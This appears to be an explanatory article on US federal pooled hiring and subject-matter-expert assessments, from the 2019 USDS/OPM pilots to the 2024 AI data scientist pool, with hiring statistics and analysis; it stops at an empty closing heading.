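# Pooled hiring and subject matter expert assessments in the US federal AI talent surge

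## How federal hiring screened technical applicants before 2019

Pooled hiring lets several US federal agencies fill similar jobs from one announcement, one set of applicants and one assessment. For technical jobs, agencies have combined it with assessment by subject matter experts (SMEs), who practise the occupation and decide which applicants are qualified. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, began testing expert assessment in 2019 with the US Digital Service (USDS), a group of technologists in the Executive Office of the President. They later used expert assessment to build lists of candidates for several agencies. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) required a pooled hiring action for AI specialists, and OPM has continued to run pools under President Donald Trump.

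Both changes responded to faults in competitive hiring, the usual route into most federal jobs. Competitive hiring is open to the public and follows rules on public notice, assessment and preference for military veterans. It dates from the Civil Service Act of 1883, which Congress passed to replace appointment by political or personal connection. About 1.2 million people held jobs in the competitive service in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

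### From announcement to offer

Each job on the General Schedule (GS), the main federal pay scale, has a grade and a four-digit occupation code called its job series. In 2018, a senior IT specialist might have been a GS-13 in the 2210 series. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the minimum qualifications for each series and delegates the examining of applicants to the agencies.

An agency begins with a job analysis, which identifies the position's tasks and the competencies (knowledge, skills and abilities) they require. It may reuse an old analysis if the job has changed little. Personnel staff and the hiring manager then write an announcement and post it on USAJOBS, the government's jobs website. The announcement must state the grade, the duty location, the number of vacancies, the required qualifications and how the agency will rate applicants.

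After a job announcement closed, the agency's human resources (HR) office checked eligibility, meaning whether the law permitted the applicant to hold the job, which usually depended on citizenship. HR then checked qualifications. Agencies could use written tests, work samples or structured interviews for this, but many relied on an occupational questionnaire. Applicants rated their own skills on this form, often from 1 to 5, and their answers produced a score.

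From 2010, agencies had to use the scores for category rating, in which HR sorted applicants into at least two quality groups, such as "best qualified", "well-qualified" and "qualified". HR sent the names in the highest group to the hiring manager on a certificate of eligibles, the official list from which a manager may select. The manager read the applications, interviewed some candidates and made a selection. Candidates could decline the agency's offer, so the number of selections can exceed the number of hires.

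OPM's target for the whole hiring process was 80 days. The manager's part could take up to 47 days, according to Federal News Network's autumn 2019 report *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot*.

### How unqualified people reached the list

The questionnaire favored confident applicants. An applicant who marked 5 on every line landed in the top category, while a more careful expert who marked some lines 3 or 4 could fall into a lower one and never come to the manager's attention. An HR specialist checked these ratings against the résumé. A specialist trained in hiring rules can confirm that a résumé mentions network security and covers enough years of work, but it usually takes someone from the field to judge whether the applicant did that work well, or did it at all.

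The U.S. Digital Service's *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments*, a web page published with OPM, describes the self-ratings as "often over-inflated". It also criticises the use of very long résumés, which favoured applicants who already knew how federal hiring worked. USDS was not neutral, because it was promoting an alternative, but the weakness of self-ratings is plain from the form's design, since applicants knew that their own answers would decide their rank.

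Veterans' preference made the consequences of a poor screen more serious. Under category rating, a manager could choose anyone in the highest category, but could not pass over a veteran with preference to select someone without it from the same category. Under *Recruitment and Selection Through Competitive Examination* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, veterans with a compensable service-connected disability of 10 per cent or more also went to the top of a ranked list. This rule did not apply to professional and scientific jobs at GS-9 and above.

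An agency could ask to pass over a veteran, but it needed a "proper and adequate reason", such as a medical or suitability ground or another reason published in OPM's examining handbook. The agency itself decided most requests, while OPM decided those involving veterans with a disability of 30 per cent or more. Until the request was decided, the agency could not appoint a candidate it could reach only by passing over the veteran, unless it had several positions to fill and held one open for the veteran.

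In a hypothetical case, an agency advertises one GS-13 job running cloud computing systems, and 80 people apply. Thirty give themselves top marks on nearly every question. The HR specialist finds the expected terms in 20 of their résumés and places those 20 applicants in the highest category. One of them is a veteran who has managed IT contracts but has never run a cloud system. Two others are engineers who have run them for years. A third engineer, who gave herself lower marks on a few questions, is in the next category and does not appear on the certificate.

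The manager interviews the veteran and both engineers and learns who can do the work, but HR has already declared all three qualified. The manager can appoint the veteran, try to pass over the veteran, or return the certificate without a selection and start again. If the agency had tested cloud skills before drawing up the list, this veteran would not have been on it. A veteran who had those skills would still have ranked ahead of both engineers.

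The fault in the example is the order of the steps, and USDS took the same view. "You should only apply preference after someone is actually deemed qualified," Stephanie Grosser of USDS said in 2019, in remarks reported by Federal News Network. She was describing the first trials of expert interviews, in which applicants had to pass before preference applied.

### How common the problem was

In January 2021 Federal News Network reported data from the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, on competitive job postings open to the public. In 90 per cent of them, the hiring agency relied solely on applicants' answers to a self-assessment questionnaire to decide whether they had the necessary experience. The figure was published after the first expert trials, but those covered only a handful of vacancies and would hardly have changed it. It is consistent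 with OPM's account, repeated by the Congressional Research Service, that many HR offices used questionnaires as their primary assessment tool.

Federal News Network reported in 2019 that about half of the technical positions agencies posted on USAJOBS led to a hire. The article also describes managers who received long lists of "qualified" candidates, found that they were not qualified, and came to see the competitive process as a waste of time.

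The first figure probably explains part of the second, but a posting can also fail because the preferred candidate declines, the budget disappears or the manager leaves. The article does not break down the reasons or give a hiring rate for non-technical jobs to compare with the rate for technical ones. The evidence linking self-assessment to empty posts is therefore mainly what managers and USDS staff reported from experience.

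Some of these rules have since changed. From 29 May 2025, agencies needed OPM's express permission to use self-assessments to rate and rank applicants, but not to check eligibility and minimum qualifications. OPM (2025) introduced the "rule of many" in September 2025, under which an agency ranks candidates by score and refers those above a cut-off, or a set number or percentage of the highest scorers. The bar on passing over a veteran for a lower-ranked non-veteran remains.

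### Sharing a certificate with another agency

A certificate often holds more good candidates than its agency has jobs. For a long time, a department could share a certificate only among its own bureaus, so the surplus was of little use to the rest of the government. The Treasury, for example, could not give a list to the Department of Energy. Congress removed that limit in the *Competitive Service Act of 2015* (2016), which became law on 18 March 2016. OPM's regulations took effect in February 2017, and *Competitive Service Act*, a set of questions and answers from OPM, explains them.

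Any agency that issued a competitive certificate for a permanent or term job could share it, and none had to. Several conditions applied to the agency that produced the list:

- It must have intended to hire from the list itself. An agency could not run a competition only to supply others, although it could share a list from which it had in the end selected nobody.
- Its announcement must have told applicants that other agencies might use the list, and it had to remove the names of applicants who had not agreed to this.
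- It had to settle any objections to candidates, including requests to pass over veterans, and then close and audit the certificate before sharing it.

The statute allows the second agency to fill a job in the same series and at a "similar" grade. OPM read this strictly, requiring the same grade, duty location and full performance level (the highest grade the job could lead to). A list for GS-13 IT specialists in Washington therefore could not fill a GS-14 post there or a GS-13 post anywhere else. OPM wanted to be fair to people who had not applied, since someone who ignored a job in Washington might have wanted the same job in Portland, Oregon.

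The receiving agency did not have to advertise the job to the public again, but it needed a current job analysis to confirm that the competencies the first agency had assessed were the right ones for its own vacancy. It also had to tell the candidates on the list that it was considering them. Before selecting any of them, it had to notify its own employees of the job, give them up to 10 business days to apply, and review their qualifications. Displaced employees with priority rights also came first. The agency then had to apply veterans' preference again, and permission one agency had won to pass over a candidate with that preference did not carry over to the next.

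All of this had to fit within 240 calendar days, with no extension. The period began when the first agency issued the certificate to its own manager, not when the second agency received it. If the first manager took 47 days to choose, 193 days were left for the audit, the transfer, the internal notice and the second agency's interviews.

Agencies also had trouble finding shared lists of candidates. OPM suggested that they look through USAJOBS for announcements that mentioned sharing, or ask one another at meetings of personnel chiefs. Agencies had to keep records of sharing but did not have to report it, so there was no routine count of how many people were hired this way.

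The receiving agency also had to rely on the first agency's ratings, so a shared list saved time only to the extent that the original screening was sound. The receiving agency could hold informal interviews or read writing samples when choosing among candidates, but under the rules in the eCFR it could not reassess them to rate or rank them again. If the first agency had relied on a questionnaire, the second received the same inflated scores and unqualified candidates.

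The pools of the following years began under these conditions. OPM has since issued an interim final rule on shared certificates and pooled hiring for jobs common across government, effective 15 October 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026).

### Direct-hire authority

Managers frustrated with certificates could fill some technical jobs through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint any qualified applicant without rating and ranking the field or applying veterans' preference. According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, OPM must first find either a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. It can make that finding on its own, for one agency or for the whole government. An agency can also request the authority for particular positions and supply documentary evidence, such as the results of earlier recruitment.

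Under direct hire, the agency must still post the vacancy on USAJOBS, observe the priority rights of displaced federal employees and confirm that the person it appoints meets the requirements of the job, but it does not rank the candidates. In the invented example above, the manager could have appointed either engineer on the day of the interview, and a qualified veteran would have received no preference over other candidates.

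By the end of 2018, government-wide direct-hire authorities covered many technical jobs. Agencies had been able to use direct hire for information security specialists in the 2210 series at GS-9 and above since June 2003. In October 2018, OPM added various scientific, engineering and mathematical occupations, as well as higher-grade cybersecurity jobs. An authority for AI jobs followed at the end of 2023.

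Direct hire let agencies hire without ranking applicants, but they still had to decide who was qualified, and they could do that as badly as before if HR staff relied on the same résumés and self-ratings. Under OPM's guidance, agencies also could not share direct-hire lists with each other, because the 2016 act covers only certificates from competitive examining. An agency that found five good engineers by direct hire and needed only one could not use the act to refer the other four to another agency.

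## The first expert assessment pilots, 2019 to 2022

In January 2019, USDS and OPM set out to test whether agencies could screen applicants better under existing competitive hiring law. They called their method the Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA). Subject matter experts would define the required competencies and test applicants against them before HR declared anyone qualified.

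The first two pilots ran that spring at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and at the National Park Service, part of the Department of the Interior. Both agencies were hiring GS-13 IT specialists. The method took so much of the experts' time that USDS accepted only agencies with at least five vacancies for the same role.

### How the assessment worked

The process began with a job analysis workshop for SMEs, HR specialists and hiring managers. The U.S. Digital Service (USDS) guide for agencies, *Job analysis workshop*, allots 16 hours. Participants listed the tasks a new employee would perform from the first day, grouped them into competencies and decided how proficient an applicant had to be in each. They also wrote questions for two structured interviews, in which interviewers ask applicants set questions and rate the replies against answers agreed in advance. HHS scheduled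 only nine hours and ran out of time, so USDS staff spent three weeks finishing the work with the SMEs by email and phone.

HR then wrote a short, plain-language announcement that used the SMEs' competencies as the qualifications. The National Park Service's *Information Technology Specialist* (2019) asked for experience within the last three years in areas such as cloud technologies, firewalls or scripting. The Park Service warned applicants that experts would read only the first three pages of a résumé, and HHS set the limit at two. USDS wanted these limits to offset the advantage of long, federal-style résumés.

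HR first removed applications that had no résumé or came from ineligible applicants. Two SMEs independently read each remaining résumé, and a third broke any tie. Applicants who passed had a telephone interview with one SME about the breadth of their knowledge. If they passed that, a different SME interviewed them in more depth. Applicants had to pass both interviews to receive the 70 points that counted as a passing score, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Understanding the SME-QA Process*. HR applied veterans' preference to those who had passed, sorted them into quality categories and sent the certificate to the hiring manager. The manager could interview them again or choose from the résumés and interview transcripts.

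Subject matter experts (SMEs) decided who was technically qualified, and HR did not repeat that judgement. HR checked that the SMEs had tied each rejection to a required competency and explained it in enough detail for someone to retrace the decision later. HR also remained responsible for eligibility, grade requirements and veterans' preference. SMEs took a three-hour course on merit principles and hiring rules, according to Federal Times' *Can agencies improve hiring by letting current feds in on the process* (2019).

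Some HR staff doubted that this was allowed. One specialist wanted to re-examine every veteran whom the SMEs had rejected, until OPM said the written reasons were sufficient. Margaret Weichert, OPM's acting director, addressed the wider doubt in a memo to agencies, *Improving Federal Hiring through the Use of Effective Assessment Strategies* (2019). It confirmed that SMEs could determine qualifications as long as they did not also make the selections, and that agencies could adopt SME-QA immediately.

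### Results of the 2019 pilots

At HHS, 164 people applied. Subject matter experts (SMEs) passed 103 of them on their résumés, 54 after the first interview and 36 (22 per cent) after the second. At Interior, 224 people applied, and the SMEs passed 78 on their résumés, about 40 after the first interview and 25 (11 per cent) after the second. The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) compares these results with earlier IT hiring at the same agencies, where HR had found 51 per cent of applicants qualified at HHS and 95 per cent at Interior.

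| Hiring action | Found qualified | Selected | Selected, as share of qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, average of earlier actions | 124 | 3 | 2% |
| HHS, pilot | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Interior, one earlier action | 73 | 0 | 0% |
| Interior, pilot | 25 | 13 | 52% |

Managers selected more people from much shorter lists. Interior had planned to fill seven vacancies but selected 13 people, HHS selected seven people for 10 vacancies, and all 20 accepted.

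The selection rates exaggerate the improvement, because shortening a list raises the rate even if the manager picks the same people. Three selections from HHS's list of 36 would have given a rate of 8 per cent, more than three times the old rate. The number of selections is a better guide, but the comparison does not adjust for the number of vacancies, which affects it. If an earlier HHS action had three vacancies, for example, three selections would have filled them all.

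The baselines are also weak. USDS and OPM did not assign vacancies at random to the old and new methods. HHS's baseline averages five earlier hiring actions, but Interior's is a single action that produced no selections. Weichert reported that more than half of all competitive certificates across government led to no hire, so Interior's result was ordinary. USDS and OPM had also looked for agencies that had received certificates without qualified candidates, so the next attempt might well have gone better under any method. The pilots also had extra help from USDS, which managed them and whose administrator, Matt Cutts, advertised the jobs to about 500,000 Twitter followers.

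USDS measured quality by the number of selections. It did not report how well the new employees later performed, or test whether any rejected applicants could have done the job. The pilots therefore show that managers were more willing to hire from the SMEs' lists, which is weaker evidence of quality than better job performance would be.

A smaller test supports the use of experts more directly. The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019), a study of lessons from the pilots, describes how USDS had two HR specialists review all 388 résumés against the SMEs' own criteria. The specialists' decisions differed from the SMEs' and varied widely from each other's. Written criteria were evidently not enough for HR specialists to judge résumés as practitioners did. The SMEs did not always agree either, and a third reader had to settle 27 per cent of the reviews at HHS and 20 per cent at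 Interior. About two-thirds of the applicants who passed the résumé review did not get through the interviews, so relying on the experts' résumé review alone would have produced much longer lists.

Four of the 36 qualified applicants at HHS were veterans, as were five of the 25 at Interior. Many other veterans failed the assessments, but those who passed kept their full preference and competed against far fewer people. Private-sector applicants did about as well as federal employees and contractors at HHS, but worse than they did at Interior. USDS concluded that the résumé page limit did not significantly help or harm applicants, although those with résumés of one page or more than 10 pages fared worse on average than those in between.

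### Time and cost

Hiring managers made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the certificates, compared with a government-wide average of 37 days to make a selection. The comparison is loose because USDS counted only the first of several selections in each pilot. Still, the managers had less to sort through, and the SMEs had already asked the technical questions.

The SMEs' work came before the certificate, and it was slow. HHS took three and a half months to get from announcement to certificate, so it had passed OPM's 80-day target for the whole hiring process before the manager received any names. USDS's final report gives two and a half months for Interior, while its later summary, *Results*, gives two. Interior was faster mainly because it booked the second interview as soon as an applicant passed the first, while HHS completed all its first interviews before scheduling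 any second ones.

The U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* reports that an average hiring action took 690 hours of staff time, with eight SMEs working 57.5 hours each and two HR specialists working 115 hours each. USDS calculated that this cost $6,692 per hire if the agency made five hires and $3,346 if it made 10. It estimated that the cost per hire would match an industry average of $4,425 at six hires, but its own figures imply a total of about $33,500, or nearly $5,600 per hire. At that total, an agency would need eight hires to get below the industry average, and four to get below USDS's benchmark of $10,561 for external hires by federal agencies.

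On this basis, Interior's 13 selections were cheap and HHS's seven cost slightly more than the industry average. The estimate leaves out the USDS staff who designed the workshops, trained the SMEs and kept the work on schedule. An agency running the process alone would need its own staff for this work. USDS recommended a dedicated project manager for each hiring action.

### The limit on applicants

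Every additional applicant took up experts' time. The HHS pilot called for as many as 157 interviews. USDS eventually allowed two hours per interview, including preparation and notes, which would make about 314 hours. If 1,000 people had applied and passed at the same rates, the experts would have needed about 1,900 hours for more than 950 interviews.

USDS found that more than 100 to 200 applications would overwhelm a group of eight to 10 subject matter experts. Agencies could not lawfully set an arbitrary limit on how many applicants who passed the résumé review got interviews, so both pilots limited the number of applications instead. Each job announcement was to close at midnight on the day it reached 100 applications, and both closed within two days.

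The U.S. Digital Service acknowledged that this favoured "the fastest applicants and those who receive advance notice over the most qualified". Both agencies had emailed their own employees about the jobs, while an outsider who checked USAJOBS once a week could have missed them. The SMEs could choose only from people who had applied in time. At Interior, they placed one of the 25 qualified applicants in the top category, compared with 15 of 36 at HHS.

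The U.S. Digital Service's *Creating a SME-QA job announcement* describes the drawbacks of two ways to word the limit. If an agency accepted only the first 100 applications, the announcement might close within hours, perhaps before people in other time zones had started work. Keeping it open until midnight let people apply after work, but could leave the SMEs with many more applications than planned. Interior received more than twice its nominal limit.

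USDS proposed several remedies:

- Agencies could assign more SMEs or cut the first interview to 30 minutes.
- Better software could take over the scheduling and record-keeping that staff had done by hand.
- Several agencies could hire together for the same role, sharing their SMEs and vacancies, which would also allow a longer application period.

USDS decided against having algorithms read the résumés. Amazon and Google had told USDS that they had tried this and given it up, partly because the algorithms reinforced existing bias. USDS also rejected lengthy tests, which it expected would deter the strongest applicants.

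### Faster assessments in the second round

USDS tried some of these changes in 2020 at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programmes, and at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A written assessment replaced the first interview, and applicants booked their own interview times. A new résumé review tool collected two independent ratings for each applicant, added a third SME's rating if the two differed, and let HR approve the SMEs' reasons or send them back. These pilots took 5.5 weeks from announcement to certificate.

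The tool accounts for only part of the gain. Résumé review took 19 and 12 days in the first two pilots and under a week with the tool, but the U.S. Digital Service's *Preparing for Resume Reviews* describes an agency that finished in five days with spreadsheets and a dedicated HR project manager. The SMEs at CMS were also much stricter at the résumé stage, passing 38 of 238 applicants for product manager jobs, or 16 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at HHS. Only 15 of the 38 passed the written assessment, which left few interviews to hold, and 12 qualified.

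At CMS, people from the private sector made up half of the applicants and two-thirds of those who qualified, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Round Two Pilots*. At EPA, which was hiring personnel security specialists and kept its announcement open for one day, they made up 12 per cent of applicants, and none were among the eight who qualified.

The figures below, from USDS's summary of results, cover all 13 actions that individual agencies had completed by 2022.

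| Agency and job | Vacancies | Applicants | Qualified | Selected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, IT specialist | 10 | 164 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| Interior, IT specialist (2019) | 7 | 224 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Interior, IT specialist (repeat) | 8 | 200 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| CMS, product manager (2020) | 8 | 238 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| CMS, product manager (repeat) | 9 | 215 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| CMS, data scientist | 9 | 202 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
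| Homeland Security, IT security | 20 | 170 | 26 | 18 | 13 |
| EPA, personnel security | 4 | 112 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| EPA, IT specialist | 4 | 102 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| General Services Administration, user experience designer | 3 | 146 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| General Services Administration, contract specialist | 50 | 1,208 | 203 | 30 | 25 |
| State, grants management | 8 | 115 | 27 | 8 | 8 |
| State, foreign affairs officer | 20+ | 695 | 238 | 76 | 73 |

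Every action led to at least one hire, compared with about half of the technical postings in Federal News Network's 2019 report. The gap partly reflects the number of vacancies, since an agency with eight posts to fill is more likely to make at least one hire than an agency with one. Eight of the actions were in the 2210 series, including those for CMS's product managers and data scientists. Together they had 75 vacancies and 1,515 applicants, of whom 149 qualified, 81 were selected and 66 accepted.

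EPA's search for IT specialists had the weakest results. Only two of the 102 applicants qualified, one took a job, and three of the four vacancies stayed open. USDS did not publish an explanation. The SMEs may have set the bar too high, or few of the roughly 100 early applicants may have had the right skills.

The Department of Homeland Security had 20 vacancies for IT security jobs and 26 qualified candidates. It selected 18 of the candidates, and 13 accepted. Seven posts remained open even though eight qualified candidates had not been selected.

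The two largest actions left far more people unplaced. The General Services Administration found 203 contract specialists qualified and selected 30, although it had 50 vacancies. The State Department selected 76 foreign affairs officers for about 20 advertised vacancies and had 162 qualified candidates left.

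## Shared applicant pools for data and AI jobs, 2020 to January 2025

Many agencies needed only one or two people in a given role, too few to justify running an SME-QA alone. In 2020, USDS and OPM tried the joint hiring that USDS had proposed after the first pilots.

They began with customer experience strategists, who study how the public uses government services and how agencies could improve them. Twenty experts from nine departments assessed 844 applicants and found 44 qualified (5 per cent). The agencies had advertised 30 vacancies, but their priorities changed during the COVID-19 pandemic and only 15 remained. Managers made 26 selections and 19 candidates accepted, according to the U.S. Digital Service. Three agencies that had not signed up at the start also selected people from the list, which helps explain why more candidates accepted jobs than the original agencies had vacancies.

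### The 2021 data scientist action

In August 2020, USDS and OPM began a larger hiring action with the Chief Data Officers (CDO) Council, which brings together the officials responsible for data at federal agencies. Ten agencies joined at first, with about 62 vacancies between them. According to USDS's *Government-wide hiring*, 23 data scientists from eleven agencies served as subject matter experts. In FedScoop's *USDS pilot to hire data scientists at 10 agencies*, Amy Paris of USDS said that agencies with few experts could "rely on other, larger agencies".

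The announcement opened on 11 January 2021 with a limit of 500 applications and closed in less than 48 hours, after 513 people had applied. USDS had hoped in 2019 that pooling would allow a longer application period, but a joint announcement also attracted more applicants. There were about 22 applicants for each SME, near the top of the range USDS had considered manageable in the first pilots.

Applicants completed a multiple-choice questionnaire with some technical questions, a technique USDS was trying out. SMEs then reviewed résumés of up to three pages and held structured interviews, according to the CDO Council's *SME Qualification Assessment Hiring Pilot* (2021). They finished in March and found 107 applicants (21 per cent) qualified.

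Agencies with different needs shared this one list. They hired the data scientists as program analysts (series 0343) at GS-13 and GS-14, and OPM announced a separate data scientist series, 1560, later that year, as Federal News Network reported. USDS later noted that data jobs cover several kinds of work. Data analysts describe data, data engineers build the systems that deliver it, and data scientists build models to explain or predict outcomes. Some data scientists specialise in finding causes and others in machine learning. A candidate who met the common standard could therefore still lack the specialty a particular manager needed.

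### How many data scientists took jobs

The published results differ because they come from different dates and count different things:

- The CDO Council reported 29 acceptances after two months.
- Berry, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hiring a Data Scientist in the Federal Government*, a toolkit for agencies, report 46 offers.
- USDS's summary of results, which runs into 2022, gives 105 selections and 50 accepted offers.

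The count of 46 offers must be incomplete, because 50 people accepted offers. It is most likely an early figure from 2021, although the toolkit appeared in October 2024. The certificate stayed open until spring 2022, and agencies outside the original ten could hire from it. USDS lists 15 participating agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which were not among the ten FedScoop named at the launch. Another 21 people accepted jobs between the CDO Council's count and USDS's.

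The 105 selections may represent fewer than 105 offers or people, because a manager may select someone who withdraws before the agency makes an offer, and two managers may select the same person. Fifty people agreed to take a job, but they probably filled fewer than 50 of the original 62 vacancies, because some of the jobs were likely at agencies that joined later.

USDS also told FedScoop that it would follow the new employees' progress. Its summary of results contains only the hiring counts, so it does not show whether the SMEs picked people who did well in the job.

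### Acceptances in pooled and single-agency actions

By 2022, USDS and OPM had completed 17 SME-QA actions involving 42 agencies. Four of the actions were pooled.

| Hiring action | Vacancies | Applicants | Qualified | Selections | Accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer experience, GS-13 to GS-15 | 15 | 844 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
| Customer experience, GS-13 | 15 | 553 | 47 | 31 | 12 |
| Data scientist, GS-13 and GS-14 | 62 | 513 | 107 | 105 | 50 |
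| Grants management, GS-11 | 15 | 749 | 102 | 41 | 13 |
| All four pooled actions | 107 | 2,659 | 300 | 203 | 94 |
| All 13 single-agency actions | 160+ | 3,791 | 633 | 203 | 180 |
| All 17 actions | 267+ | 6,450 | 933 | 406 | 274 |

Managers happened to make 203 selections each in the pooled and single-agency actions. Of these, 94 pooled selections (46 per cent) and 180 single-agency selections (89 per cent) led to an accepted offer.

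The grants action almost certainly involved multiple agencies, but the only evidence is its heading. USDS lists it by occupation, as "Grants: multiple offices", as it does the customer experience and data actions, and lists single-agency actions under the agency's name. Without the grants action, the pooled rate would be 81 of 162, or 50 per cent, so the gap does not depend on it.

Part of the gap may come from several agencies selecting the same person. If three agencies select one data scientist and she accepts one of the jobs, that could add three selections and one acceptance to the totals. The data scientist hiring action produced 105 selections from a list of 107 people, and USDS's totals fit two extremes. Agencies may have selected 105 different people, 55 of whom did not take a job, or they may have made all 105 selections from the 50 people who accepted, about two each, so that everyone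 selected took a federal job.

An early count from the first customer experience action is a partial check, because it covers people. Agencies had made offers to 22 of the 44 qualified candidates, and 17 of those 22 (77 per cent) had accepted. That is much closer to the single-agency rate, and with so few people, two or three more acceptances would have matched it.

Differences between occupations explain less of the gap, since the pooled acceptance rate was lower for both data scientists and grants specialists. When CMS hired data scientists on its own, 11 of the 14 people it selected accepted (79 per cent), compared with 48 per cent in the pooled action. For grants specialists, all eight people the State Department selected accepted, compared with 13 of 41 in the pool. The grades differed, with the pooled grants jobs a grade lower than State's, which may have put some candidates off. The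 State Department's large foreign affairs action does not account for the gap, since the single-agency rate without it is 84 per cent.

Delay is another possibility, since a candidate whom a second agency contacts six months after the assessment may have taken a job elsewhere. Acceptances in the data scientist action slowed after the first two months, which is consistent with this, but they would also have slowed if agencies had filled most of their vacancies. USDS's summary does not give candidates' reasons for declining.

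Pooling clearly required managers to make more selections for each hire, but whether it left a larger share of qualified candidates without a job depends on which actions one compares. Of the 300 qualified candidates in the pooled actions, 31 per cent accepted a job, compared with 28 per cent in the single-agency actions. The single-agency figure rises to 43 per cent if two very long lists, for contract specialists and foreign affairs officers, are excluded.

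### The 2023 executive order and the AI data scientist pool

OPM kept running pools after these trials. In 2023 it added a feature called Talent Pools to USAJOBS, which made shared lists easier for agencies to find. That year it also launched joint hiring actions for HR specialists, data analysts and IT product managers, according to *Strengthening and Empowering the Federal Workforce*, an archived government progress page.

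President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave OPM 90 days to coordinate a pooled hiring action for AI talent across agencies, "informed by subject matter experts and using skills-based assessments". It also required OPM to review the need for direct-hire authority. In December, OPM authorised direct hire for AI jobs in several series, from GS-9 to GS-15, until the end of 2028.

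The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined OPM's response. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how ten subject matter experts from nine agencies met to discuss a data scientist position and the skills it required. OPM posted the job announcement in January 2024.

GAO does not give the announcement's number, but the details match OPM's *Cross-Government Hiring*, the form agencies used to request the list. That form has the same number as OPM's *Data Scientist* (2024), the application questionnaire, which was open from 29 January to 2 February 2024. All three sources almost certainly concern the same hiring action, which was for GS-14 data scientists in the 1560 series. ClearanceJobs reported that OPM would accept no more than 750 applications.

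OPM used a government-wide direct-hire authority, although its earlier guidance did not let agencies share direct-hire lists. OPM ran the recruitment itself and issued a certificate to each agency that asked for one. It still called this a shared certificate, and the form includes no explanation of how this fitted the earlier guidance. OPM left each agency to decide whether it could properly use the announcement to fill its own vacancies.

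### A lighter screen than in 2021

OPM used three assessments: an application questionnaire, a review of academic transcripts and a structured résumé review by SMEs. The questionnaire asked applicants whether they had at least one year of experience in each of three areas:

- writing code that used or developed machine learning models
- analysing data with a range of tools
- working with stakeholders to define what they needed and deliver it on time.

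Applicants had to answer yes to all three questions. They also needed a relevant degree, or at least 30 semester hours of relevant courses plus experience.

In 2021, applicants faced technical questions and structured interviews as well as a résumé review. OPM's 2024 form lists no interview or technical test, so the SMEs' résumé review was the main check on applicants' claims about their skills. That is better than a questionnaire alone, but in the 2019 pilots about two-thirds of the applicants who passed the SMEs' résumé review did not pass the interviews that followed. The proportion may have been different for data scientists, but the 2024 list probably included people an expert interviewer would have rejected.

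Leaving out the interviews saved the subject matter experts' time and suited a process meant to move quickly. But managers who wanted to test candidates' technical skills now had to do it separately, and several agencies might interview the same person, even though pooling was meant to let them share that work.

### What an agency had to do to use the list

An agency could not simply open the list and call a candidate. OPM's form sets out these steps:

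1. Identify a GS-14 data scientist job, or an equivalent, for which the agency had funding. The agency had to classify the position (formally assign its series and grade) before making a selection.
2. Appoint a Shared Certificate Coordinator, who had to be a federal HR specialist certified in competitive examining and trained by the USAJOBS office.
3. Request the list through the USAJOBS Agency Talent Portal, then send OPM a separate form naming the HR contacts and hiring managers.
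4. Have a hiring manager or SME certify that all three kinds of experience were important to the job and necessary from the first day.
5. Confirm that the agency had cleared its reemployment priority list, which covers certain former employees with a right to be considered first.
6. Review the candidates, record any selections and return the certificate to OPM, which checked that the position was classified and that the candidates had not withdrawn.
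7. Make a tentative offer and tell OPM whether the candidate had accepted.

Most of these steps protect the fairness or accuracy of the hire. The fourth, for example, should have kept out an agency that actually wanted a data engineer. But an agency with one vacancy, no trained coordinator and an unclassified position had a lot to do before it could hire anyone.

### No published count of hires from the pool

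GAO rated the pooled hiring requirement "fully implemented", meaning that the agency's evidence fully satisfied the wording of the order. The order required OPM to coordinate a pooled hiring action using subject matter experts and skills-based assessments, and OPM did so. The order set no hiring target, and GAO did not report how many applicants qualified or how many agencies used the list.

OPM does not appear to have published the number of people hired from this pool. OPM (2024), a November fact sheet on the agency's AI work, included the "large-scale hiring action for data scientists" but gave no result for it. OPM should have been able to report a result, because agencies had to tell it the outcome of every tentative offer. It also planned in 2023 to develop a way to track candidates hired through pools. OPM was still offering the list in 2025, when it added a check for that year's hiring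 freeze to the request form.

### Hires across the AI talent surge

The government published totals for the wider "AI talent surge", the recruitment drive that the order began. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that agencies hired more than 150 people between 30 October 2023 and 31 March 2024. It counts another 22 hired through USDS and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme that places senior technologists in agencies for a year.

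Few if any of these people can have come from the 2024 data scientist pool, because OPM expected to issue its first certificates in April, after the period had ended. The task force's table does not list pooled hiring separately. Its entry for agency hiring combines every route agencies used, and the agencies supplied the numbers. About 30 per cent of the announcements for AI and related jobs used direct-hire authority, but this figure does not measure the share of hires.

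Later totals are higher. In GovCIO's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, White House official Olivia Zhu put the total at more than 200 AI technologists. OPM's November fact sheet listed more than 250 AI practitioners over the previous year. Some of them may have come from the pool, but neither source breaks down its total by hiring route.

The categories are also loose. The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, program managers and recruiters as well as data scientists. Zhu referred to technologists and OPM to practitioners, and neither source defines its term. The increase from 150 to 250 may therefore partly reflect a change in who was counted.

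Agencies told the task force that they still planned to hire more than 500 people by September 2025, not counting the Department of Defense, and that they needed over 350 more to meet current needs. If agencies left the data scientist list unused, low demand for AI skills is therefore unlikely to be the reason, but they may not have had funded GS-14 vacancies that matched it.

### The August 2024 hiring memo and OPM's targets

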